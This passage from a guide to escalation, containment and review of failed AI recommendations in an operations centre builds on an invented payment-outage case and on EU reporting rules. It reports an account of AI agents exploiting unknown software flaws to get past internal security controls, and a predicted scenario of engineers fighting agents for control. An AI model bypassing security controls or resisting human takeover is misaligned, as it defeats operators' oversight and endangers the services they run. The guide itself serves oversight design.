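Scoring takes time, and an operator who wants to avoid waking a colleague can easily score a case too low. Some events should therefore lead to escalation automatically. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report smallpox regardless of the number of cases. The invented centre has four such triggers:

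| Trigger | Whom to call |
|---|---|
| The AI system proposes an irreversible action on disputed evidence | Shift lead, before anyone acts |
| A recovery check fails after an operator has followed advice | Shift lead, who opens the recommendation track |
| Two fixes for the same incident have failed | Shift lead and the engineer who owns the service |
| Two operators report the same error in the AI system's advice | AI platform engineer on call |

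Evidence counts as disputed if a record contradicts the recommendation, a query the recommendation depends on returned no data, or a second person or method produces a different diagnosis. The centre should list its irreversible actions in advance so that operators don't have to debate whether an action can be reversed during an incident.

The second trigger would have applied to case 3127 at 02:25, which was 26 minutes before the rollback.

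*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on live services, shows why the number of failed attempts matters when deciding whether to escalate. In one run, the coding agent Claude Code correctly identified the faulty service in an online shop. It then made two configuration changes that did not help and proposed a patch that the test system's safety rules rejected. It tried the correct remedy, a rollback, only two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late to work. A person called in after the second failure might have suggested the rollback while it could still help.

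The fourth trigger applies even if neither error caused harm, because two reports of the same error may indicate a faulty document or data source that affects everyone. The engineer needs only a few minutes to check, which is worthwhile even though the reports may be mistaken. Two operators can share a misunderstanding, and three in four of the recommendations that operators at the invented centre reject are right.

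Staff will soon start to ignore a trigger that goes off constantly. The centre should record how often each trigger leads to a call and how often the call was justified, and narrow any trigger that mostly produces false alarms.

### When a review is worth the delay

For decisions that no trigger covers, a simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer would catch the error, *L* the loss if someone acts on wrong advice, and *c* the cost of the delay while the reviewer looks. Escalate when:

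*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the AI system recommends moving all payments to a second data centre. The recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong move would cost $200,000. Waiting for a review costs $5,000. A reviewer who catches 62.5% of errors, as the centre's operators do, prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.625 × $200,000 = $6,250, so the review is worth the delay. A reviewer who catches only 40% prevents an average loss of $4,000, which is less than the cost of waiting. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 50%.

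DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule for AI agents that can ask a person for help. An agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. In this example, that is 97.5%, so the agent would escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds 2.5%. The rule assumes that the person is always right. With a reviewer who catches 62.5% of errors, the threshold for being wrong rises to 4%.

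Reviewers also reject sound advice, and accounting for this can reverse the decision on whether to escalate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares the agent's chance of being right with the reviewer's. Ignoring the cost of further computing, the agent should escalate when its chance is below the reviewer's minus *c*/*L*. The invented centre's operators make the right choice in about 91% of cases, because they wrongly reject 7.8% of good recommendations. This would put the threshold at 88.5%, so nobody should escalate advice that is 95% likely to be right.

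The two rules give different results because they use different costs for rejecting sound advice. The simple rule sets this cost at zero, while *Knowing When to Ask for Help* sets it equal to the cost of acting on wrong advice. The actual cost will usually be somewhere in between. In the data centre example, the review prevents $1,250 more in losses than it costs, and the reviewer has a 7.4% chance of rejecting sound advice. The review is therefore worthwhile if such a rejection costs less than about $17,000.

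The simple rule also leaves out several other things:

- A reviewer who catches an error may not know what to do instead, so the loss may still happen.
- A caught error can reveal a fault that would have affected other decisions, which makes the review more valuable.
- The reviewer may have to leave another incident, which raises *c*.
- An average loss hides rare disasters, and some losses, such as a death after a bad dispatch decision, have no agreed price. This is one reason for keeping the automatic triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two approaches, with escalation if the chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set limit.

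The hardest number to obtain is *p*. The centre can start from the 4% average error rate in its audits and use a higher figure if the evidence has gaps. It should not rely on the AI system to decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and let them act on their prediction or escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

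The models also differed in how cautious they were. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when told that its accuracy was about 53%. By the researchers' estimate, Llama 3.3 70B would escalate more than half even if told that its accuracy was 100%. Telling a small Qwen model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of right choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Allowing it to reason at length as well raised this to 78.8%. Newer models may do better, but a centre would have to test its own.

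Microsoft's post says that unnecessary escalation does little harm and late escalation can do a great deal. This is true if the operator can act and call for a review at the same time, as with a restart that does no lasting damage. Delay then does almost no harm, so almost any doubt justifies a call. Operators need to weigh these harms mainly when an action has to wait for the reviewer's answer.

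### Failures too small to escalate singly

The late refunds scored 2, which is too low to justify waking an engineer. Suppose each such mistake costs the centre $300 in staff time and compensation, and finding the cause would take $2,000 of an engineer's time. A single case doesn't justify the search, but if the same fault leads operators to close 12 such alerts in two weeks, it has cost $3,600 and will cost another $1,800 every week.

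Gomez and colleagues studied whether the criteria in AI laws and similar frameworks would bring serious incidents to the attention of governments. They developed eight criteria, including the severity of harm, irreversibility, near misses and whether an incident shares a cause with earlier ones. When they applied these criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lesser alert and three warranted no international response.

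Gomez and colleagues' main finding is that escalation criteria depend on clear definitions and on data that somebody holds, and that gaps in either create blind spots. They also describe four design flaws in current rules. The most relevant to an operations centre is that rules which assess incidents one by one miss harm that accumulates. One of their examples is the use of the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole pattern might score 4 or 5. They contrast one-by-one assessment with EU rules that require financial companies to combine technology incidents that have the same root cause.

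The test relied on the researchers' own judgement, and their account of it is not entirely consistent. They report that grouping the image cases raised the severity enough for escalation, but also that the group did not reach the escalation threshold, level 4, in any single category of harm. It scored 3 in several categories, but the framework had no way to add these scores up. The invented centre's table has the same weakness because it uses only the highest score. A simple remedy is to treat a case as level 4 if three or more factors score 3.

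Gomez and colleagues also discuss ongoing harm, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a large population. Escalating every instance would mean escalating constantly, so they propose tolerance limits, which banks already use for fraud losses. An organisation agrees on categories of harm, monitors each one continuously and escalates when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally.

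Tolerance limits and grouping failures by cause both apply to an operations centre, but the criteria about harm crossing borders do not. Gomez and colleagues warn that too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish what is normal. A centre is better placed to use tolerance limits because it handles many recommendations, 1,000 a week in the invented centre. It can group failures by the document, data source or model version in their decision records.

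Suppose staff normally reopen six wrongly closed refund alerts every two weeks, for various reasons. An alarm set at 12 would go off by chance in about 2% of two-week periods, or roughly once every two years. It would go off in 54% of periods if the rate doubled and in 94% if it tripled. Once the 12 cases are treated as one failure, they score 3 for the number of decisions affected, and the AI platform engineer gets a call.

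The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. Papapanagiotou (2025) proposes in conference slides that users should find an operations agent helpful at least 70% of the time. This target would identify an agent that annoys its users but could miss one whose wrong advice is convincing. A limit can also make the usual level of error seem acceptable. If six wrongly closed alerts every two weeks are never investigated, nobody will learn whether they are easy to prevent, so the centre should investigate a few of them each quarter.

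### Who should respond first

So far, a person has received both the alert and the recommendation. Some engineers now want AI agents to respond first and decide when to call a person. Boris Tane (2026) argues for this in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*. Lorin Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicting how it will go wrong.

Tane argues that companies designed alerting around the scarcity of human attention. They set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, and so ignore weak signals, such as slightly slower responses, until the problem is serious. An agent can examine all these signals at any hour. It would close false alarms and record its reasons, fix what it can, and page an engineer only for new kinds of problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company around this idea.

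Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses its AI model, Claude, as the first responder when the systems that test and release its software fail. Half of Claude's first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the quickest have identified the cause in four minutes or less. Claude follows written rules about when to page someone, such as when the error rate is above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release period. Most fixes arrive as proposed code changes that an engineer reviews.

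This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no error rate or comparison with human responders. Mistakes in an internal test system also do not directly affect customers. The account shows that the arrangement is workable for one team, but not that the agent makes better decisions.

Hochstein accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but he worries about complex ones that they try and fail to resolve. Their attempts make the incident worse, and people join only after several failures. These people then have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents themselves, which may still be making changes. He imagines people "fighting the agents" for control. As evidence that agents can behave unexpectedly, he cites OpenAI's account of how its agents used unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls and caused security incidents at OpenAI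 and Hugging Face.

The dispute is largely about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond its ability. Tane's plan depends on this ability, because the agent decides which problems are novel. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results are discouraging, although their tasks did not involve operations.

Agents do fairly well on isolated faults. Tian and colleagues cite results from *SREGym* (2026), a test on live systems, in which the best agents correctly diagnosed up to 72.6% of faults and repaired up to 78.5%. In *SRE-Marathon*, where about 60 faults arrived within an hour and about six were active at any time, no method repaired more than 2.4% of them before they ended. The highest overall score was 41.3 out of 100. The conditions were deliberately extreme. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and the agents could act only once every two minutes, so even a competent engineer might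 have repaired few of them.

The same test provides some evidence for Hochstein's prediction. When four of the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5, users experienced 24–51% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same agents reduced such requests by 6–23%. A centre therefore cannot assume that an agent that helped with one model will still help with another.

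None of the agents attempted a forbidden operation, and they made few changes even as faults accumulated, which does not fit the picture of agents fighting for control. Instead, most wrote far more reports. One went from about four per turn to more than 35, which could overwhelm the people it was supposed to help. The test scored agents on their own repairs, so it cannot show whether they would have called a person in time.

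Tane and Hochstein disagree more about who should act first than about who should investigate first. Tane suggests giving the agent read-only access at first. A team picks its noisiest alert, has the agent post its findings before any engineer looks, and after two weeks counts how often the engineers reached a conclusion the agent had missed. Hochstein's scenario, by contrast, requires an agent that can change the live system without approval.

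The invented centre could follow Tane's suggestion and let the AI system investigate every alert first, while a person still approves every change. It should not let the system close alerts on its own, because the phishing trial showed that people catch some of the real problems an agent dismisses.

### Stop rules for agents that act

A centre that lets agents make changes can reduce the risk Hochstein describes by deciding in advance when they must stop:

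- **Attempts.** After two failed repairs, the agent stops and pages a person. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that may take up to 20 steps and process 150,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. This limits cost but could still allow many harmful changes.
- **Time.** A person gets a page after 15 minutes, even if the agent reports progress.
- **Worsening.** If errors or delays increase after a change, the system undoes the change and pages a person. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares a similar rule in STRATUS, the repair agent mentioned earlier, to a rollback mechanism.
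- **Irreversible actions.** A person approves them in advance. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) allows automatic approval only for low-risk actions that can be undone.
- **Takeover.** When a person takes charge, the agent automatically loses its permission to make changes and hands over a list of everything it has tried.

The takeover rule most directly addresses Hochstein's fear that people will have to fight the agents. Software outside the agent has to enforce all five rules, since an agent that misjudges an incident may also misjudge whether a limit applies. The rules cannot help with harm that no measurement shows. They also do not guarantee that the person who takes over can understand the system after several automatic changes.

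Escalation also depends on someone being free to respond. Dai and colleagues built a system that escalates less when the staff on call are busy. Overall, it escalated 36.5% of decisions, compared with 43.8% for a version with a fixed threshold, and slightly fewer of its repairs failed or did harm. But when staff were at 80% of maximum load, it escalated only 2.8%, compared with 7.2% for the fixed version. Staff are busiest during large incidents with several interacting faults, which is when Hochstein expects agents to do the most damage. The invented centre should call in more people when the load rises, rather than escalate less, and suspend the agents' permission to make changes if nobody is available to supervise them.

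## Withdrawing bad advice and notifying those affected

The rollback at 02:51 restored payments in case 3127, but the old restart guide was still in the knowledge base and the collector was still offline, so the next operator who saw a slow checkout could have received the same wrong advice. The centre therefore has to withdraw the advice, find earlier decisions it affected and tell the people who need to know.

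### What to save first

Most ways of withdrawing advice change the AI system and can destroy evidence. Someone who corrects the restart guide, for example, may overwrite the sentence that misled the system. Whoever leads the recommendation track should first copy the following, starting with whatever will disappear soonest:

- telemetry that the monitoring system is about to delete
- the decision record, including the exact text the operator saw
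- the guide in the version that the AI system retrieved
- the current model version, prompt, tools and permissions
- a few sentences from each operator involved, written before they discuss the case

Withdrawing bad advice and notifying those affected should take minutes. If the advice could do serious harm in that time, the shift lead should first switch off the AI system, which leaves most of the evidence intact.

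*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators need organisational as well as technical context, including changes made since the system went live, the documented safeguards, and who approved what. In case 3127, staff would want to know who owned the restart guide and whether anyone had noticed that the collector was offline. If a vendor hosts the model, the centre should also ask the vendor to keep its logs.

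### Six ways to contain the failure

The table lists the choices from narrowest to widest.

| Step | When it fits | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark one recommendation as wrong | The error looks like a one-off | A few minutes | The next operator gets the same advice |
| Block one source document | Staff have traced the error to it | The document's correct parts disappear too | Copies remain available |
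| Disable one type of advice | One type is dangerous or often wrong | Operators do this part of the work alone | The same wrong diagnosis leads to other bad advice |
| Remove permission to act | The AI system is making or publishing things it should not | A person has to approve each step | Queued actions still run, or people follow the bad advice by hand |
| Return to an earlier version | Errors began soon after an update | The centre loses later improvements | The earlier version has faults of its own or no longer exists |
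| Switch to fallback mode | The cause is unknown, or the possible harm is severe | Every case takes longer | There are too few staff, or they are out of practice |

Blocking a document often fails to withdraw its advice because the same content exists elsewhere. Another team may have copied the restart guide into its own wiki, and records of past cases may repeat the guide's reasoning. Staff should search the knowledge base for the guide's key sentences as well as its title.

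Disabling restart advice would not have been enough in case 3127. The AI system would still have treated the checkout as overloaded, and might have recommended adding checkout servers. The extra servers would have sent even more retries to the struggling payment service.

The Meta case showed that permission to act includes permission to publish. The invented centre's AI system cannot change the payment service, but the centre can restrict who sees the system's output.

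Returning to an earlier version is difficult because the model, prompt, tools and knowledge base all change separately. Reverting only one of them can create an untested combination or bring back an old fault. For example, if engineers wrote prompt version 18 because version 17 ignored database alerts, anyone who goes back to version 17 needs to know this. Each version should therefore list the faults it fixed. An earlier version would not have helped in case 3127 because it would have used the same old guide.

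A centre may be unable to roll back a hosted model because the vendor has withdrawn the earlier version or changed the model's behaviour without changing its name. The centre can then restore only its own prompt, tools and documents. If that doesn't help, it has to switch to a backup model it has already tested or to fallback mode.

### Choosing how wide to go

Wider steps are safer but take more staff time. If the invented centre's AI system issues 50 restart recommendations a week, and each case takes 15 minutes longer without one, disabling them adds 12.5 hours of work a week. Fallback mode adds 250 hours a week.

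It makes sense to choose the narrowest step that is sure to cover the cause. When nobody knows the cause, the centre can start with fallback mode and narrow the restriction as it learns more. This adds about 12 hours of work for one eight-hour shift, which is a small burden if the possible harm is severe.

Case 3127 had two causes, so the centre applies two restrictions. It blocks the restart guide. It also hides all diagnoses involving the payment service until the collector works again, because the AI system treated missing data as a sign of health and could make the same mistake without the guide.

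Staff then check that the restrictions work. They replay case 3127 by running the AI system on the stored inputs again, several times because its answers vary. If it recommends restarting the checkout even once, the restriction is too narrow. Each restriction also needs an owner and a review date, or it may stay in place for months after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

### Finding earlier decisions

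A look-back is a search for earlier decisions affected by the same failure. It relies on the grouping by root cause in Gomez and colleagues' framework. In the worked example below, the AI system has cited the restart guide in 120 recommendations.

Staff first define the shared cause precisely. According to the guide, a sudden rise in retries means the checkout is overloaded. This was true until 2 March, when engineers made the checkout retry failed payments automatically. Since then, a rise in retries has usually pointed to trouble in another service. The look-back therefore covers restart advice that relied on this rule after 2 March. Starting from the first complaint would miss months of cases.

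They then search the decision records for the guide's identifier and find the 120 recommendations. The number of decisions affected puts the failure at severity 4, so the centre calls the head of operations. Thirty of the recommendations were made before 2 March, while the guide was still correct, which leaves 90 to check.

The query finds only recommendations that cite the guide, but the AI system may have taken the same rule from a copy of the guide or a past case. To check, staff read 30 randomly chosen restart recommendations that do not cite the guide. If none of them relies on the rule, staff can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such recommendations do.

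Next, they rank the 90 cases by possible harm. Restarts with many payments waiting come first, because a restart can interrupt payments in progress and the checkout may then send them again. Cases where the service soon slowed down again come second, because the real fault may still be there. The table shows the result.

| Group, in order of checking | Cases | Minutes per case | Checked | Advice was wrong | Could not be checked |
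|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with many payments waiting | 12 | 60 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Service slowed down again within an hour | 18 | 30 | 16 | 13 | 2 |
| Other accepted restarts | 40 | 15 | 33 | 8 | 7 |
| Operator rejected the advice | 20 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | | 78 | 42 | 12 |

The whole search takes about 33 hours, but the first group takes only 12. Some of the advice was right even though the guide was outdated, because the checkout can still be overloaded.

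To correct the cases, the centre has to fix their effects as well as their labels. It searches its payment ledger for duplicate charges after all 70 restarts, then refunds the 31 customers it charged twice, four of them in case 3127. Staff had given case 3127 a reversibility score of 1 because they assumed its effects could be undone in minutes, and they now raise the score to 3. They also find two faults in the second group that nobody had repaired. They correct the outcome in all 42 records so that the AI system does not later retrieve a wrong restart as a success.

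The report on the look-back should list the 12 unchecked cases on their own line. With those cases unchecked, the number of wrong recommendations is between 42 and 54. If they went wrong as often as the others in their group, there would be about five more, or 47 in total. The true number could easily be higher, because missing telemetry is often why a case cannot be checked, and it also leads the AI system to wrong diagnoses. A centre can sometimes check for harm even when it cannot check the diagnosis. Here the ledger covered all 12 cases in the most serious group, including the three whose telemetry was gone.

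### Conditions for restart

The head of operations signs the restart at the invented centre, for the reasons given earlier. The signature should depend on a written list:

- The cause is known, or the part of the AI system that might contain it stays restricted.
- The AI system no longer gives the bad advice when staff replay the affected cases.
- It has run in shadow mode with an acceptable error rate.
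- Staff have finished checking the most serious group in the look-back.
- Every shift knows what went wrong and what has changed.
- The shift lead can still switch the system off without asking anyone.

The AI platform engineer signs off on the test results, and the operations procedures manager signs off on the corrected guide. Neither should be able to approve the restart alone, because the engineer's team may want its product back in use and the procedures manager is responsible for the document that caused the failure.

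An "acceptable error rate" needs a number of cases as well as a percentage. If the centre wants to be 95% confident that less than 4% of restart advice is wrong, it needs 74 restart recommendations in a row without an error, because 0.96 multiplied by itself 74 times is just under 5%. If it allows one error, it needs 117 recommendations. At 50 restart recommendations a week, 74 take about ten days and 117 take a little over two weeks. Types of advice that the failure did not affect can return sooner.

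If the head of operations decides to restart the AI system earlier, for instance because staff cannot cope without it, the record should name the condition the centre skipped and the extra checks that replace it.

### Telling the vendor and the customers

To reproduce the failure, the vendor needs the time, versions, inputs and exact output, with customers' personal data removed. The centre should ask whether the vendor has changed anything recently and whether other customers have reported the same problem. The vendor could learn from case 3127 that its model treated an empty query as evidence of health.

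These requests work better if the contract already covers them, because otherwise the centre depends on the vendor's goodwill. The contract can require the vendor to keep logs for a set period, announce changes to the model, keep earlier versions available for a while and answer urgent questions within a fixed time.

Customers mainly need to know how the failure affected them. The centre should tell the 31 customers it charged twice how much it took, when it will return the money and whom to contact. Customers whom the advice did not harm do not need a message. Contracts with business customers may set notification deadlines, often counted from when the centre became aware of a problem, so the timeline should record that moment. An early message can say that the cause is still under investigation, but it should not blame "user error" or "the AI" before the review has established what happened.

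### Which uses are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, which Annex III lists by use. Two entries matter for operations centres. One covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The other covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, or that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities.

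The second entry is fairly clear, but the first depends on what "safety component" means. The EU changed the definition in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a safety component either is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. A system used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act's recitals, which explain its intentions, also exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

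The table applies these rules to typical uses. Apart from the first row, the answers are judgements that a lawyer would have to confirm.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Recommending how to prevent an overload on a power grid | Probably | Failure could endanger people |
| Forecasting electricity demand to reduce costs | Probably not | The purpose is efficiency |
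| Diagnosing faults in a telephone network | Depends | A failure could cut off emergency calls |
| Sorting security alerts | Probably not | The purpose is cybersecurity |
| Diagnosing faults in a payment service | Probably not | Annex III does not list it |

The Copenhagen model used to detect cardiac arrests during calls would fall under the emergency-call entry if a centre introduced it after the rules begin to apply. A tool that only transcribes calls might be exempt. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* quotes the Act's exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

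To clarify these boundaries, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports, and accepted comments until 23 July. The draft can change, so a centre should not base its classification on it alone. Technical standards are also late. As of October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

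### What the centre would have to do

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. Most operations centres are deployers, but one that builds its own assistant around a vendor's model may be both.

Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems four duties that bear directly on failed recommendations:

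- **Monitor.** The deployer watches how the system operates, following the provider's instructions.
- **Suspend.** If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it stops using the system and informs the provider and the authority without undue delay.
- **Inform.** If it identifies a serious incident, it immediately tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
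- **Keep logs.** It keeps the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as it controls them, for at least six months unless other law says otherwise.

A six-month look-back would have been too short at the invented centre, because case 3127 happened in September or later, more than six months after the guide became wrong on 2 March.

Sidhu and colleagues quote a definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance on reporting includes misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions.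 A wrong recommendation could therefore qualify as a serious incident if it leads to one of these harms.

Providers must report as soon as they establish that the AI system caused the incident or probably did. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the latest dates:

| Event | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
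| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware, so a centre that waits three days to call its vendor may have already missed the two-day deadline. The first report is allowed to be incomplete. While investigating, the provider must not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause without first informing the authorities. This is another reason to copy everything before changing a prompt or a document. If the centre cannot reach the provider, Article 26 makes the centre responsible for reporting.

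The definition omits much that a centre should care about. Gomez and colleagues point out that nearly all of its categories require harm to have occurred. At the invented centre, the rollback advice that would have destroyed payment records scored 4, but an operator rejected it, so nobody would have to report a similar near miss under the Act. It is also unclear whether a blackout that engineers end after six hours is "irreversible", although a death during it would have to be reported.

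Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, they go to the EU's AI Office if the same company developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, as the Future of Life Institute text shows. Reports involving critical infrastructure still go to national authorities.

### Duties in force and duties to come

The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses in Annex III, including Article 26, to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the provisions that define them. The duty therefore probably binds no one before December 2027, although the text does not say so directly.

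Systems already in use on that date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Replacing the underlying model to repair a failure might count as such a change and bring the whole system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many dispatch centres, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft that November.

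The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial companies to report major incidents in information and communication technology, whatever the cause, including an operator acting on an AI system's advice. If the invented centre belongs to a payment company in the EU, DORA matters more to it than the AI Act.

Gomez and colleagues list some of its thresholds for a major incident: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and a financial impact above €100,000. An incident that affects a critical service generally counts as major if it crosses at least two thresholds. The company must then send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is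 due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. If the incident affects clients' financial interests, the company must also inform them without undue delay.

Case 3127 lasted 41 minutes from alert to rollback and would probably not count as a major incident on its own. But the look-back found 27 wrong restarts that operators had accepted. Because these share a root cause, DORA requires the centre to add up their effects before deciding whether it must report them.

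The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that, since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of digital products, including software vendors, to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident. This duty could apply if an attacker exploited a flaw in the vendor's product to plant false instructions, but it would not apply if a guide were simply outdated.

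| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report major technology incidents (DORA) | Financial companies | 17 January 2025 |
| Support staff in learning to use AI (AI Act, Article 4) | All providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers of digital products | 11 September 2026 |
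| Report serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 formally, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Monitor, suspend, inform and keep logs (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Bring existing high-risk systems into line (AI Act, Article 111) | Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

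## Reviewing the incident

When the review of case 3127 begins, the payment service is healthy and the old restart guide is no longer in the knowledge base. The centre still has to explain why the AI system recommended restarting the wrong service, why the operator agreed, and why customers waited another 26 minutes after the restart had visibly failed. Reviewers settle the timeline first, then the causes, then the actions and their owners.

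### When to hold the review and who attends

The invented centre holds a full review of every recommendation failure that scores 3 or 4 for severity. This includes the rejected rollback, which harmed nobody. Less severe failures, grouped by cause, go to a weekly meeting.

An early review lets the centre hear from people while they still remember what they saw, and request the vendor's data before it is deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. But the look-back and the tests on the AI system can take two weeks, so the centre meets twice, once within three working days to agree on the timeline and again within three weeks to settle causes and actions. It makes urgent repairs, such as restarting the offline collector, without waiting for either meeting.

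The first meeting needs the operator, the colleague who rolled back the release, the shift lead, the AI platform engineer, the operations procedures manager and an engineer who knows the checkout. Someone from outside these teams chairs it. The operator's manager stays away so that people can speak freely. The head of operations joins the second meeting because somebody there has to commit staff time to the actions.

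### The timeline

An ordinary incident timeline has one column of events. The timeline for a failed recommendation needs five, because the AI system may not have had all the facts, and the operator may not have seen everything the AI system had.

| Time | What was true | What the AI system had | What it recommended | What the operator saw | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:40 | Release 4.2 goes live and starts to fill the payment service's memory; the collector stops | No memory data from now on | Nothing | Nothing unusual | Nothing |
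| 02:10 | The payment service stalls, so the checkout retries | A sharp rise in retries; the time of the release | Nothing yet | An alert for slow checkout | Operator opens the case |
| 02:14 | Memory is still filling | The same, plus the old restart guide and an empty memory query | "Checkout is overloaded. Restart it." | The advice and "86%"; the empty query is one click away | Operator reads the advice |
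| 02:16 | No change | No change | No change | No change | Operator accepts the restart |
| 02:20 | The restart has cleared the retries, but the fault remains | Normal response times | Nothing | Normal response times | Operator turns to another case |
| 02:25 | Retries build up again | Slow responses, still no memory data | Nothing | A second alert | Operator searches the checkout's logs |
| 02:51 | The rollback removes the fault | The rollback | Nothing | Recovery | Colleague rolls back release 4.2 |

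Each entry should link to a record or name the person whose memory it relies on. If the AI system stored its reasoning, the reviewers can check it for a false assumption. However, Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, so a false assumption found there is only a lead to follow up.

The reviewers fill in the "what was true" column last, and the chair covers it while the group discusses whether the operator acted reasonably. Dekker's *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* calls it one of the safest bets that investigators know more about an accident than the people caught up in it. With the column covered, a restart at 02:16 looks like a sensible response to a familiar problem. The search through the checkout's logs after 02:25 is harder to defend, because the failed restart was evidence against the diagnosis.

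### Replaying the case

The AI platform engineer now replays case 3127, but the AI system may answer differently each time. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that a hosted language model can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make it always choose the most likely next word. This happens because the servers handle requests in batches of varying size, which changes the rounding errors. A model on a local machine, handling one request at a time from a fixed random seed, reproduced its answers exactly.

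With a hosted model, the engineer has to repeat the replay and estimate a rate. In case 3127, 6 of the first 20 replays recommend restarting the checkout. The estimated rate *p* is 30%. For *n* = 20 replays and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson method gives this 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 15% to 52%

The error was not a rare one-off, but the centre cannot yet tell whether the same inputs would produce it one time in seven or one time in two.

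The engineer then changes one condition at a time and compares how often the error recurs. Twenty replays are too few for this. Even if the AI system repeated the error only once in 20 replays with the corrected guide, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. About 120 replays of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 15%. The centre settles for 100 under each of six conditions. At 26 cents each, the cost Bi and colleagues reported for their most accurate setup, the 600 replays cost $156.

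| Condition changed | Error repeated in 100 replays | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 23–41% |
| Current restart guide | 12 | 7–20% |
| Missing memory data restored | 9 | 5–16% |
| Previous model version | 28 | 20–37% |
| Prompt that adds "an empty query means unknown" | 14 | 9–22% |
| Current guide and memory data together | 1 | 0–5% |

The previous model version makes no clear difference, so the latest update probably did not cause the failure. The other changes all help.

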